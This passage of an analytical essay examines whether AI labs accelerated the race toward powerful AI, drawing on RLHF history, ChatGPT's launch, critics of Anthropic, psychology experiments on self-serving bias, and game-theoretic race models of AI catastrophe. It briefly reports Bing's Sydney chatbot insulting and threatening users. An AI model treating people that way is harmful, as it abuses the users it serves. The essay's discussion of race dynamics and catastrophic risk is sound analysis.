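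Within weeks, Microsoft provided a natural experiment of sorts by releasing a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Christiano's opponent took its behavior as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had just done a poor job, since Google's chatbot LaMDA, also trained without RLHF, did not repeat itself as Sydney did.

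The opponent also pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. DeepMind is a partial exception, because it published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Irving, who helped lead that project, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. The method therefore spread largely through one small circle of safety researchers, which makes it harder to say that somebody else was about to invent it. Still, LaMDA suggests that a company could build a passable chatbot without RLHF. Perhaps RLHF saved the industry some months of clumsier methods, but it is difficult to argue that it saved years.

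### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT somewhat hastily on November 30, 2022. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, AI companies were then fairly cautious about releasing models, but OpenAI abandoned that caution because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product.

Anthropic did have such a product, the first version of its chatbot, Claude, which it had trained that spring and was keeping for safety research. If Mallaby's account is right, Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI over safety, did not prevent a race to release by holding Claude back, because OpenAI hurried once it believed they were about to release a chatbot.

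The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January. Google declared a "code red". Fortune (2023) reported on an internal memo, first described by CNBC, in which Google told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response. Google then merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and introduced its first Gemini model in December 2023. A few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Hassabis had said that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He told Mallaby "This is wartime" a few months after the launch.

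Google's executives agree that the company already had the technology. Crouse's *Google's Hassabis* (2025) reports Hassabis as saying that labs had abilities like ChatGPT's before OpenAI turned them into a product. The executives are less consistent about how long Google would have withheld the technology. Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that in a different world Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports him as saying that LaMDA was not yet reliable and that Google chose to wait for safety reasons.

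Pichai had a motive for saying this, since people kept asking him how Google had missed the chatbot boom. Brin was less flattering to the company, saying that Google was "too scared" to bring chatbots to the public because they "say dumb things", and that OpenAI "ran with it". Hassabis would apparently have waited longest. *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, an essay about his plans for AI in science, quotes him as saying that if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A few months is therefore probably the low end for the delay. A year or more seems quite possible, though competition from Meta or a startup might have shortened it.

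In 2022 Google, the company that OpenAI's founders had set out to beat, was holding back its own product. Its caution seems to have come more from fear of embarrassment than from fear of human extinction, but keeping the product in the lab still avoided starting a race, until OpenAI's release ended that restraint.

The release also changed who led in the technology, though less permanently than it seemed at the time. Within three years the lead had begun to move back toward Google, and by then both companies were racing. Goldman reports that in December 2025 Altman declared his own code red because Google's Gemini 3 was doing so well, and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

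### Claude at the frontier

Anthropic's early behavior is the best evidence against the charge that the labs sped up the race. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it had held Claude back until the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. This did not satisfy everyone. *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, an anonymous public appeal, drew a reply that people at the company were surely weighing such considerations already. The appeal's author later deleted most of its text.

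Anthropic released Claude that March. By April, a leaked pitch to investors described a plan to build a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day, at an estimated cost of a billion dollars over 18 months. Some in the safety community were dismayed, partly because they learned of the plan from a journalist.

Anthropic then began to lead in particular areas. In 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. Programmers came to prefer Claude Opus, released in March 2024, for work on large codebases. In October 2024 Anthropic was the first of the leading companies to release a system that operated a computer for the user, though it worked poorly. Three months later OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser in a similar way.

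OpenAI could not have built such a product from nothing in three months, so it must have been working on one already, and Anthropic can have affected little more than the release date. Anthropic's critic concedes that none of these releases was a major advance on the state of the art and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI. But he objects that Anthropic was still reckless, and that a safety researcher ten years earlier would have warned against building AI agents and connecting them to the internet. That may be a fair complaint about the direction of the work, but it doesn't show that agents arrived sooner because Anthropic existed.

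Claude's entry clearly changed who holds frontier AI by adding a well-funded third competitor. A third competitor can speed up a race even if it invents nothing, because the other two have one more company to fear. The rumor before ChatGPT's release is the clearest known case. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this has happened since, and Anthropic's far faster development in 2026 needs to be assessed separately.

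### Talent and money

The safety community also gave the labs people and money. Yudkowsky, who went on to warn for a decade that AI would kill everyone, introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, their first major investor. OpenAI received a $30 million grant on Karnofsky's advice, not long before Musk, its biggest backer, left. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Prominent members of the community recommended that engineers apply to Anthropic.

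Tallinn replied to the critic that leading AI founders have no trouble raising money and that without him Anthropic would have taken venture capital from the start, perhaps at a better valuation. He conceded that investors known for their concern about safety might have helped with early recruiting, but he wasn't sure. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, because he reasons that the world needs his philanthropy most if AI advances quickly. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favor.

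Tallinn is probably right about 2021. Amazon alone later invested $8 billion in Anthropic, so the company did not depend on a few worried philanthropists. His argument is weaker for DeepMind in 2010, when hardly any investors took human-level AI seriously and an introduction from Yudkowsky mattered a lot.

People are harder to replace than money. Brin credited OpenAI's insight into chatbots partly to "our people like Ilya", meaning Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to help found OpenAI. Sutskever believed in scale, and he moved from a company that was slow to act on the idea to one that built its strategy around it. But not every recruit from the safety community speeds up AI development. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. A better character might help sell more subscriptions, but it would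 be odd to say he sped up the race in the same sense as the people who trained GPT-3.

### Days, weeks or years

A few people have estimated the time gained. None used a formal model, and all said they were guessing.

| Who made the estimate | What they judged | Time gained | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | A few days, toward powerful AI | A guess that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent |
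| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks, toward human-level AI | The likely effect of extra investment |
| His opponent in the 2023 debate | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks, toward human-level AI | The same extra investment, with more weight on money aimed at general AI and on racing |
| Pichai | The release of ChatGPT | A few months, toward a public chatbot | His recollection of Google's plans |
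| The critic of Anthropic | The existence of OpenAI | At least a few years, toward a product like ChatGPT | How little rivals did before late 2022 |

Christiano's estimate for himself is a few days, or a few tenths of a percent of four years. The percentage is harder to check than the arithmetic, because he got it by placing himself among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not the top ten, and he was judging the harm done by his own work.

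The estimates for ChatGPT came from an argument about how much it had increased investment in AI. Christiano's opponent thought the increase was about $10 billion. He put total investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and guessed that it could vary by half from year to year, with products accounting for half of that variation. New products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that. Christiano objected at first that transformers, better chips, GPT-3 and Google's choices had all mattered too, and that if each got a share that large, the shares would add up to far more than the whole. He objected less once he saw how broadly his opponent defined investment, because $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the total. He thought that this much extra money might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week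 if it lasted only a year.

In 2023 Scott Alexander mentioned a much larger figure, the twelve years by which forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved up their date for superintelligence, from 2043 to 2031. He suspected that they had overreacted, and a forecast can also move because people have learned how easy something is, so the figure is not an estimate of how much OpenAI sped up AI.

The estimates of weeks and years are closer than they look because they have different end points. Getting a chatbot two years early does not bring human-level AI two years closer if later progress depends mainly on chips, which improve on their own schedule. Some people at OpenAI used this to argue for scaling up early, citing what is known as hardware overhang. If nobody scales up while chips keep getting cheaper, the first company to do so can leap ahead suddenly, so starting early makes the later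 stages more gradual. In hindsight, Christiano thought this effect was real and guessed that it outweighed all the additional safety work that slower progress would have allowed. One of Anthropic's defenders granted that GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI development with no direct benefit for safety, but still preferred what happened because it reduced the overhang.

The critic replied that chip progress depends on demand. When AI companies buy more chips, Nvidia builds more and invests more in better ones, so scaling early also speeds up growth in the hardware supply it was supposed to use up. He added that a reckless company could use the same argument for scaling early. Altman cited the overhang as a reason to prefer starting early, but later asked investors in the United Arab Emirates to fund a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, which would have increased the overhang.

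An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 also replied to the critic. He said that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong, that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, and that he would have quit years earlier if the critic's account were accurate. He did not say which claims he meant, so his reply is evidence that he was sincere but doesn't help much with the dates.

### How much each lab added

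OpenAI bears the most responsibility for speeding up the race. GPT-3 probably brought very large language models forward by a year or two, and ChatGPT brought a public chatbot forward by at least some months. ChatGPT also set off the surge in AI spending. OpenAI's effect on when human-level AI arrives is much less certain and probably smaller, from weeks to perhaps a year. Brin's account of what Google did with the technology contradicts the claim that OpenAI changed nothing because Google already had it.

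DeepMind did little to start the chatbot race, and its chief executive would have preferred a slower one. It contributed earlier by making general AI look like something a serious company could pursue and by frightening Musk and Altman into founding a competitor. In 2022 it also published a finding that a model with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the training data could beat its larger predecessor using the same amount of computing, which helped anyone who wanted to build a language model. Since 2023 it has competed as hard as the others. Nobody seems to have estimated how much time any of this saved. Google, with its own researchers, chips and data centers, would have been a major competitor without DeepMind.

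"Moderate accelerationists" is a fair description of Anthropic's founders when they were at OpenAI, but it fits the company's first years much less well. At OpenAI, the founders did much of the work on GPT-3. There is little sign that Anthropic's own releases up to 2024 brought any capability forward by more than a few months. The company's largest known effect was to alarm OpenAI into launching ChatGPT, at a time when Anthropic was holding back its own chatbot.

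## How well-meaning founders could deceive themselves

Anthropic's founders did much of the work on GPT-3, and OpenAI's founders set off a surge in AI spending, although both groups had feared a race. They may have made an honest mistake, or knowingly accepted a race as a tradeoff. It is irony in Niebuhr's sense only if something in their good intentions kept them from seeing their own part in the race.

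Founders could plausibly deceive themselves in four steps. They start with a sincere concern that AI could do irreversible harm. Worrying about this early, when few others do, they come to believe that they would handle the technology more responsibly than anyone else. They infer that they should be the ones to build it. Once they have a company with investors, employees and rivals, their judgments about risk start to favor what the company needs.

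Founders can deceive themselves without lying to anyone. The weak step in their reasoning is the belief that they will act responsibly because they saw the danger early. Seeing it early shows foresight, but it is poor evidence of how they will behave when they have a lead to protect and a fortune at stake.

Founders who believe they are trustworthy need further assumptions to conclude that they should hold power. Ian Leslie (2026), in *Reasonable and Unreasonable Men*, summarizes an article by the journalist Jasmine Sun, who asked current and former Anthropic employees how they think about their mission. She found that Anthropic's strategy assumes that somebody will build superintelligent AI whether or not Anthropic takes part, that whoever does will have enormous power, and that Anthropic is the company that should have it. If all of that is true and no government imposes a collective slowdown,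 Anthropic has a duty to build AI as fast as possible.

Leslie thinks Amodei sincerely believes he is pursuing wealth, power and the public good all at once, but finds that belief suspiciously convenient. One would normally expect a company's commercial goals to conflict with the public good at least sometimes. Leslie writes that Amodei's good intentions "always converge" with maximizing wealth and power, but "always" is too strong, since Anthropic gave up the lead in chatbots by holding Claude back in 2022. A convenient belief can also be true, but it deserves more checking than an inconvenient one, and the founders of OpenAI, at least, hardly checked it.

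Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, still believes that its founding premise was sincere. But in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he describes how compromises on safety become easier to justify. If Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead. He was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked falling behind. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually its people came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable.

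Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so that justification weakens if its staff become more charitable about OpenAI. This reasoning can reinforce itself. People who need to distrust a competitor will look for reasons to, and though some of those reasons may be good, each one makes their own company look more trustworthy by comparison.

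OpenAI's founders went through the early steps faster, since Altman suggested a five-person group to make decisions only about a month after he proposed the lab. DeepMind fits the pattern less well. The conditions its founders set for the sale to Google suggest that they didn't think good intentions were enough, at least in Google's case. When Hassabis spoke of wartime, he sounded more as if a competitor had forced him to hurry than as if he thought he had a duty to win.

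If the leaders of all three labs now believe that AI is safest with them, at most one group can be right. Leaders' feeling that they are the responsible ones is therefore weak evidence that they are.

### Niebuhr on pride

Niebuhr described this kind of error in *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, based on lectures he gave in 1939. Richard Rice explains in *Reinhold Niebuhr and the Complexities of Sin* that it starts with anxiety. People are free enough to imagine great possibilities and limited enough to know that they may lose everything. Niebuhr did not consider this anxiety a fault, but he called it pride when people try to escape it by denying their limits.

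*Man the Sinner*, Bob Patterson's study of Niebuhr's thought, describes two versions of the pride of power. Some people feel self-sufficient and don't notice how insecure they are. Others feel their insecurity acutely and seek more power to end it. The labs' founders would belong to the second group, because they wanted control of AI out of fear of what would happen without it. Niebuhr thought this remedy tends to fail because power makes other people afraid and hostile, which leaves its holder insecure again. OpenAI's history looks a lot like this pattern. Its founders started the lab because DeepMind frightened them, and later hurried out ChatGPT because of a rumor about Anthropic.

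Pride of knowledge means treating one's partial view as final. Patterson's example is the thinker who can't imagine making the mistake he has detected in others. Amodei may be another such thinker. He questioned Yudkowsky's confidence in his own small field, and years later founded Anthropic with similar confidence.

People with pride of virtue treat their own standard of goodness as final and condemn others for failing to meet it. In Patterson's summary, Niebuhr held that most evil is the work of "good people who do not know that they are not good". He also described spiritual pride, a religious form in which people identify their own righteousness with God's. This pride is hard to get rid of because a person who has been humbled can become proud of the humility.

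According to Patterson, Niebuhr thought that people's false picture of themselves is part ignorance and part pretense, and that they keep it up in order to feel secure. This blurs the line between self-deception and cynicism, so two people who agree about all the facts might still disagree about whether an executive is self-deceived or cynical.

Rice gives a small example from the theologian Langdon Gilkey, whom the Japanese interned in China during the Second World War. Gilkey served on the camp's housing committee, which asked families with older children to give up some space to families with younger ones. The parents of older children consistently refused and always had reasons. Gilkey concluded that they saw their own needs more clearly than other people's, however pressing the other people's needs were.

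Some critics think Niebuhr made too much of pride. The psychologist Carl Rogers said that in thirty years of practice he had found people's main difficulty was despising themselves, not loving themselves too much. Rice mentions the related complaint that Niebuhr described the temptations of the powerful and neglected everybody else. These are serious objections to a theory of all human beings, but they matter much less for the heads of AI companies, who are powerful and whose early emails don't suggest low self-esteem.

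### What the experiments found

Since Niebuhr wrote, economists and psychologists have tested how people's interests bias their judgment. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over a settlement for real money. If they failed to agree, they paid legal costs, and the settlement was the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award and could earn a bonus for a close guess.

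The researchers varied when the students learned which side they were on. When students knew their side before they read the file, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 higher than those playing the driver, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. All the students had the same facts and a financial reason to be accurate, so knowing their side beforehand apparently changed how they took in the evidence.

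Warning students about the bias in advance did little good, because they expected to find it in their opponents. In a later experiment, asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case cut failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. An executive who knows all about motivated reasoning may be no safer from it than anyone else, unless he or someone near him regularly writes down the case against the company.

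The bias also affects professionals. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own, which mattered in pay negotiations. The union presidents tended to name higher-paying districts than the board presidents did. The choice of comparison matters for AI labs too, because a company can look very responsible or rather reckless depending on which companies it is compared with.

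People rarely notice when they deceive themselves. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't simply believe what they like. They have to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, which they do by searching their memories and the evidence selectively. Careful reasoning doesn't protect against this and may even help people build the case. Leslie makes a similar point about Amodei, who reaches his positions "honestly and methodically". People expect Elon Musk to believe some preposterous things and discount his claims accordingly, while Amodei's sober essays make readers less wary.

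Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick called a related process "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. In an experiment they published in 1999, people played managers in a polluting industry whose members had agreed to clean up their emissions. Those who faced a weak penalty for cheating kept the agreement less often than those who faced none, apparently because the penalty made keeping it seem like a business decision about costs and the odds of getting caught. Something similar might happen at an AI company if its leaders start to treat whether to train a more dangerous model as a question about schedules and market share.

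Other research in this area has held up badly. In 2009 psychologists reported that students who had just described themselves in flattering moral terms gave less to charity, as if they had earned the right to be selfish. This would have been strong evidence for the self-deception reading, but in 2014 another group reported that it had tried three times to reproduce the effect and failed. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers could not replicate the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after outside researchers found signs of fabricated data. The effect of learning one's side early is much better evidence than either of these, but it comes from students who spent an hour or so on somebody else's lawsuit.

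Even if the result replicates, it is hard to apply to the founders because they chose their roles. Babcock and her colleagues assigned roles at random, so the roles must have caused the difference in judgment. But someone who honestly believes that a careful lab reduces risk is more likely to start one, so the fact that Anthropic's leaders believe in Anthropic doesn't show whether they are biased.

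### How a company deceives itself

A company can deceive itself only through its people and the ways they influence one another. One way this can happen is through who joins and who stays. People who think that Anthropic makes the world worse mostly don't apply, and employees who come to think so tend to leave. Those who remain will mostly agree with one another whether or not they are right, and each can take the agreement of so many intelligent, decent colleagues as confirmation. Zarkesh writes that biases are particularly hard to recognize when everyone around shares them, and that although he was already questioning the company's impact before he left, he did not fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until afterward.

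He also found it deeply unsettling to think that work he was proud of might have done harm. This would trouble anyone, but it is probably worse for people who took the job to do good. Someone who joined for the salary can admit the product is harmful and still have had a good reason for being there.

*Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) offers the most explicit model of how sincere people can form a self-deceived organization. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic about three years earlier, thinks its people will generally do whatever increases the company's power, so long as they can still seem the more virtuous side, if only compared with Sam Altman. He says they want to look good to themselves, to each other, to thinkers they admire and to history, and that the company has made serious sacrifices to that end. He thinks many of them are wholeheartedly pursuing the good, and he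 doesn't accuse them of putting on a show for outsiders.

Vendrov argues that the problem is scale, because thousands of people can coordinate only around a very short message, and Anthropic's is "we are the good guys". Staff can check with one another whether a decision looks good, but whether it is good may depend on facts about AI development that nobody in the company has been asked to work out. This explanation is hard to test, because a company that wants to look good to thoughtful people will do many of the same things as one that wants to be good. The two should differ mainly when a harmful decision looks fine to everyone whose opinion the staff care about.

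Niebuhr would have expected such self-deception. Patterson quotes him as saying that a group is "more arrogant, hypocritical, self-centered and more ruthless" than an individual. Rice explains that individuals sometimes see past their own interests and even sacrifice them, which Niebuhr considered impossible for groups. Larger institutions can also more easily make extravagant claims sound plausible, because they can present self-interest as devotion to something noble.

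An employee who would be embarrassed to seek power personally can seek it for the mission with a clear conscience. Leslie's summary of Sun's article describes people who are about to become enormously rich but work twelve hours a day, six days a week, live fairly modestly and can hardly think what to spend the money on. Their apparent lack of greed makes it easier for them, and for everyone else, to believe that the company's pursuit of power isn't greedy either.

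Leslie wonders whether a lab whose staff all share the same outlook might be more dangerous than OpenAI, with its warring factions. Quarrels at least bring objections into the open. But OpenAI's founders argued very frankly about money, motives and dictatorship in 2017, and the company still went on to scale up faster than anyone. Rice explains that Niebuhr thought people's reasoning always partly serves their own interests, so only a competing power can reliably check a group's selfishness. For AI companies, that would mean people outside the company with the authority to say no.

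### What could be hidden from people who give warnings

The main difficulty for this reading is that the leaders of these companies openly say how dangerous the technology is. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to wield it, and that people must face this "without illusions". In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Parmy Olson (2026) reports that Amodei said in television interviews in September that he agreed with Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei also concedes that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

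But those admissions are about the technology, and he could make all of them while being wrong about his own part in the danger. He could misjudge, for example, how much his company has sped up AI. Even for OpenAI, estimates of the speedup range from days to years, so people can settle on a comfortable figure without denying any evidence.

Founders could also mistake being safer than a competitor for being safe enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who covers the AI industry in a newsletter, writes that a company can be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Someone who constantly compares Anthropic with OpenAI may rarely ask whether Anthropic is safe enough.

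Founders might also deceive themselves into thinking the race is inevitable. In the same essay, Amodei calls the coming rite of passage "inevitable", and a few paragraphs later he rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. The belief that nobody can stop the race might be self-fulfilling too, especially when the people who hold it run the leading companies. Amodei has since called for pacing, which suggests he now thinks people can at least slow the race.

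Knowing that AI is dangerous does not protect anyone from these mistakes, and it may make them more likely. The more dangerous AI is, the more it matters who builds it, and the stronger the case seems for leaving it to people who take the danger seriously. So Amodei's warnings support the argument for Anthropic. Candor can also become a reason to trust oneself, much as Niebuhr's penitents become proud of their contrition. A leader who has just told a television audience that his product might kill them can easily feel that he is not fooling himself.

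Olson writes that Amodei wants it both ways, "whether from naivety or hubris", without saying which. She argues that if he truly agreed with Coxon, he would stop Anthropic's most advanced research, especially its work on AI that builds its own successors, as biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. She thinks Anthropic could still be very valuable if it concentrated on helping businesses use its existing models. That suggestion is the most awkward for him because it removes the excuse that the company must race to survive. It doesn't show that he is deceiving himself, though, since he may believe that stopping alone would leave the most advanced AI to less careful companies.

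### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, avoids that problem by granting that the labs may not be able to stop the race on their own. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (November 2026), posted under the username So8res, he starts from the fact that AI leaders themselves acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. Their excuse for building the machines anyway is that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.

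Soares says he isn't confident what the right thing to do is in such circumstances, or whether getting billions of dollars along the way changes the moral equation. But he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on a greater one, to do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*". Someone who is building it only because of a terrible race should want that race to end more than almost anyone, and should act like it. Soares does not think that Anthropic's leaders do.

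Soares, who calls the company's communications "slimy", cites a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, a claim that Coxon disavowed almost immediately. Olson reports that Amodei agreed with Coxon's warning, which makes this look less like a consistent attempt to hide the fear. Perhaps he was willing to endorse the warning in general terms but not to answer the direct question. Either way, the example doesn't fit self-deception very well, because someone who dodges a question usually knows the answer.

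Defenders can point to what Anthropic has done to change the circumstances. Zarkesh, who doubts that the company has been good for the world, credits it with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next frontier training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Leslie notes that Amodei has asked Congress to let AI companies coordinate a slowdown without breaking competition law. Soares is asking for steps like these. Nobody does everything in their power, so the dispute is over how far short Anthropic falls.

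In his January essay, Amodei defends his measured tone. He writes that when public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, and that their sensational language and extreme demands made a backlash inevitable. If he is right, speaking calmly may do more to change the circumstances than sounding the alarm. A company with customers and investors would also prefer a calm tone, so he has two reasons to use it and may not know which one motivates him.

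*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), lists several other points in the company's favor, including that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Both are answers to Soares, but the first can excuse almost anything, because if influence depends on winning, then everything the company does to win counts as changing the circumstances.

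CA23 doesn't accept the strategy either. It interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using its lead for alignment research, but the current situation suggests that the lead will be less than a month. If Anthropic's leaders are counting on a much longer one, the company's needs may have biased their judgment.

Soares and Amodei probably disagree mainly about how tractable alignment is. Amodei believes that the chance of disaster depends heavily on how carefully a developer works. If so, he can reasonably put most of his effort into building AI well, and much of the inconsistency disappears. Soares would have to show that Amodei's optimism comes from motivated reasoning. The 2013 debate counts against that, because Amodei was already more optimistic than MIRI about making AI safe when he was a biophysicist with no commercial stake in AI.

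### A cheap accusation

It is easy to accuse someone of self-deception, and the accused has no good answer. Amodei could deny it, but so would someone who was deceiving himself. Patterson, who admires Niebuhr, unintentionally shows that Niebuhr's theory can be used to accuse anyone of pride, whether they love or hate themselves. He suggests that Niebuhr might have called the self-contempt of Rogers's patients pride in disguise.

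The labs' defenders can also explain a belief by the psychology of the people who hold it, as Amodei does when he describes some people's thinking about AI risk as "quasi-religious". Some of those people may deserve the label, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Critics have interests of their own. Soares has spent years arguing that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and he co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If Anthropic succeeded, much of his career would look like a mistake. Zarkesh and Vendrov both left the company, and people who leave are more comfortable believing they were right to. Olson and Leslie write for a living, and a column concluding that an AI executive is probably doing his best wouldn't be very interesting. The experimental findings apply to all of them, including the finding that people expect the other side to be biased.

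Babcock and Loewenstein's experiment was convincing because it compared judgments made before and after people knew which side they were on. Amodei's record allows a very rough version of the same comparison. His fear of AI has grown since he acquired a stake in it, so he does not seem to have talked himself out of believing in the danger. But he does seem to have become less willing to trust competitors. In 2017 he was trying to get AI organizations to cooperate, while Zarkesh now describes Anthropic's views of its competitors and of China as "dogmatic and hawkish". Either OpenAI's behavior in between or Anthropic's need for a reason to stay ahead may be enough to explain the change.

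Negotiations over pacing may give outsiders a better look at the labs' motives. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how badly they predict text, which labs normally guard closely. Zarkesh sees this as a conciliatory gesture and a possible basis for a shared limit. He expects reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism the labs consider, and thinks even Anthropic may find it hard to separate those arguments from its competitive interests. He also admits that OpenAI may have picked a measure that favors itself, which would give Anthropic an honest reason to object.

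## When competition makes every option bad

Perhaps, as in the tragic reading, the founders saw that starting another lab would make the race worse but did it anyway because staying out looked even worse.

In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), the philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a newly elected politician who opposes torture. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around a city, and the police have caught a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician orders the torture. Walzer thought that he should give the order, that he is guilty of a serious wrong when he does, and that a good man would feel that guilt afterward. Walzer wrote of the moral politician that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him", because someone who cared only about morality would have refused, and someone who cared only about politics would pretend that his hands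 were clean.

In 1965, the philosopher Bernard Williams explained why a person can regret a wrong even when it was justified. Someone who finds that one of two conflicting beliefs is false can simply drop it, but an obligation is still real even if the person has to break it to meet another. Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter so that the Greek fleet could sail, could be in agony for the rest of his life without ever thinking that he had chosen wrongly. In a later essay on politics, Williams added that the victims of such choices can justly complain. He also saw a practical reason to want leaders who make these choices reluctantly, because those who do ugly things easily when they have to will probably do them when they don't.

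Together, Walzer and Williams set a demanding standard for calling a lab's decision tragic. Its leaders must admit that they wrong people by competing, for instance by exposing billions to a risk of death they never agreed to. They must have had no better option, even one that would have made them less important, such as campaigning for regulation from outside. And they must accept responsibility, which for Walzer meant more than feeling bad. He admired the revolutionaries in a play by Albert Camus who assassinate a Russian grand duke and are willing to die for it.

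A lab that says it did nothing wrong may be right, but then it is arguing that its choice was sound strategy rather than tragic. If a lab had a better option, it simply did wrong, however bad its leaders felt.

### How a race punishes caution

Competition can take the better options away. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, issued by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows how with a mathematical model. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

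A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or full safety if that exceeds 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams each choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity among the five lowers it to 60%. Doubling μ has the same effect, because teams cut fewer corners when skill counts for more in the race.

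Both teams would be better off if they both chose full safety, since each would still win half the time and there would be no disasters. But either could then win more often by giving up some safety, and the other would have to follow.

Knowledge about capabilities makes matters worse in this model. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(ne − e + 1). If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader who is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. For two fully hostile teams with μ = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% without this knowledge to 67% in either case.

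### When firms can watch each other

The teams in that model choose once and cannot react to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Safety, meaning roughly what researchers understand and institutions can cope with, improves at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability is above the safety level, and the risk can grow with the gap.

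The firms' behavior depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race ahead from the safety level. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing no longer is. Between these two thresholds, both racing and pacing can last.

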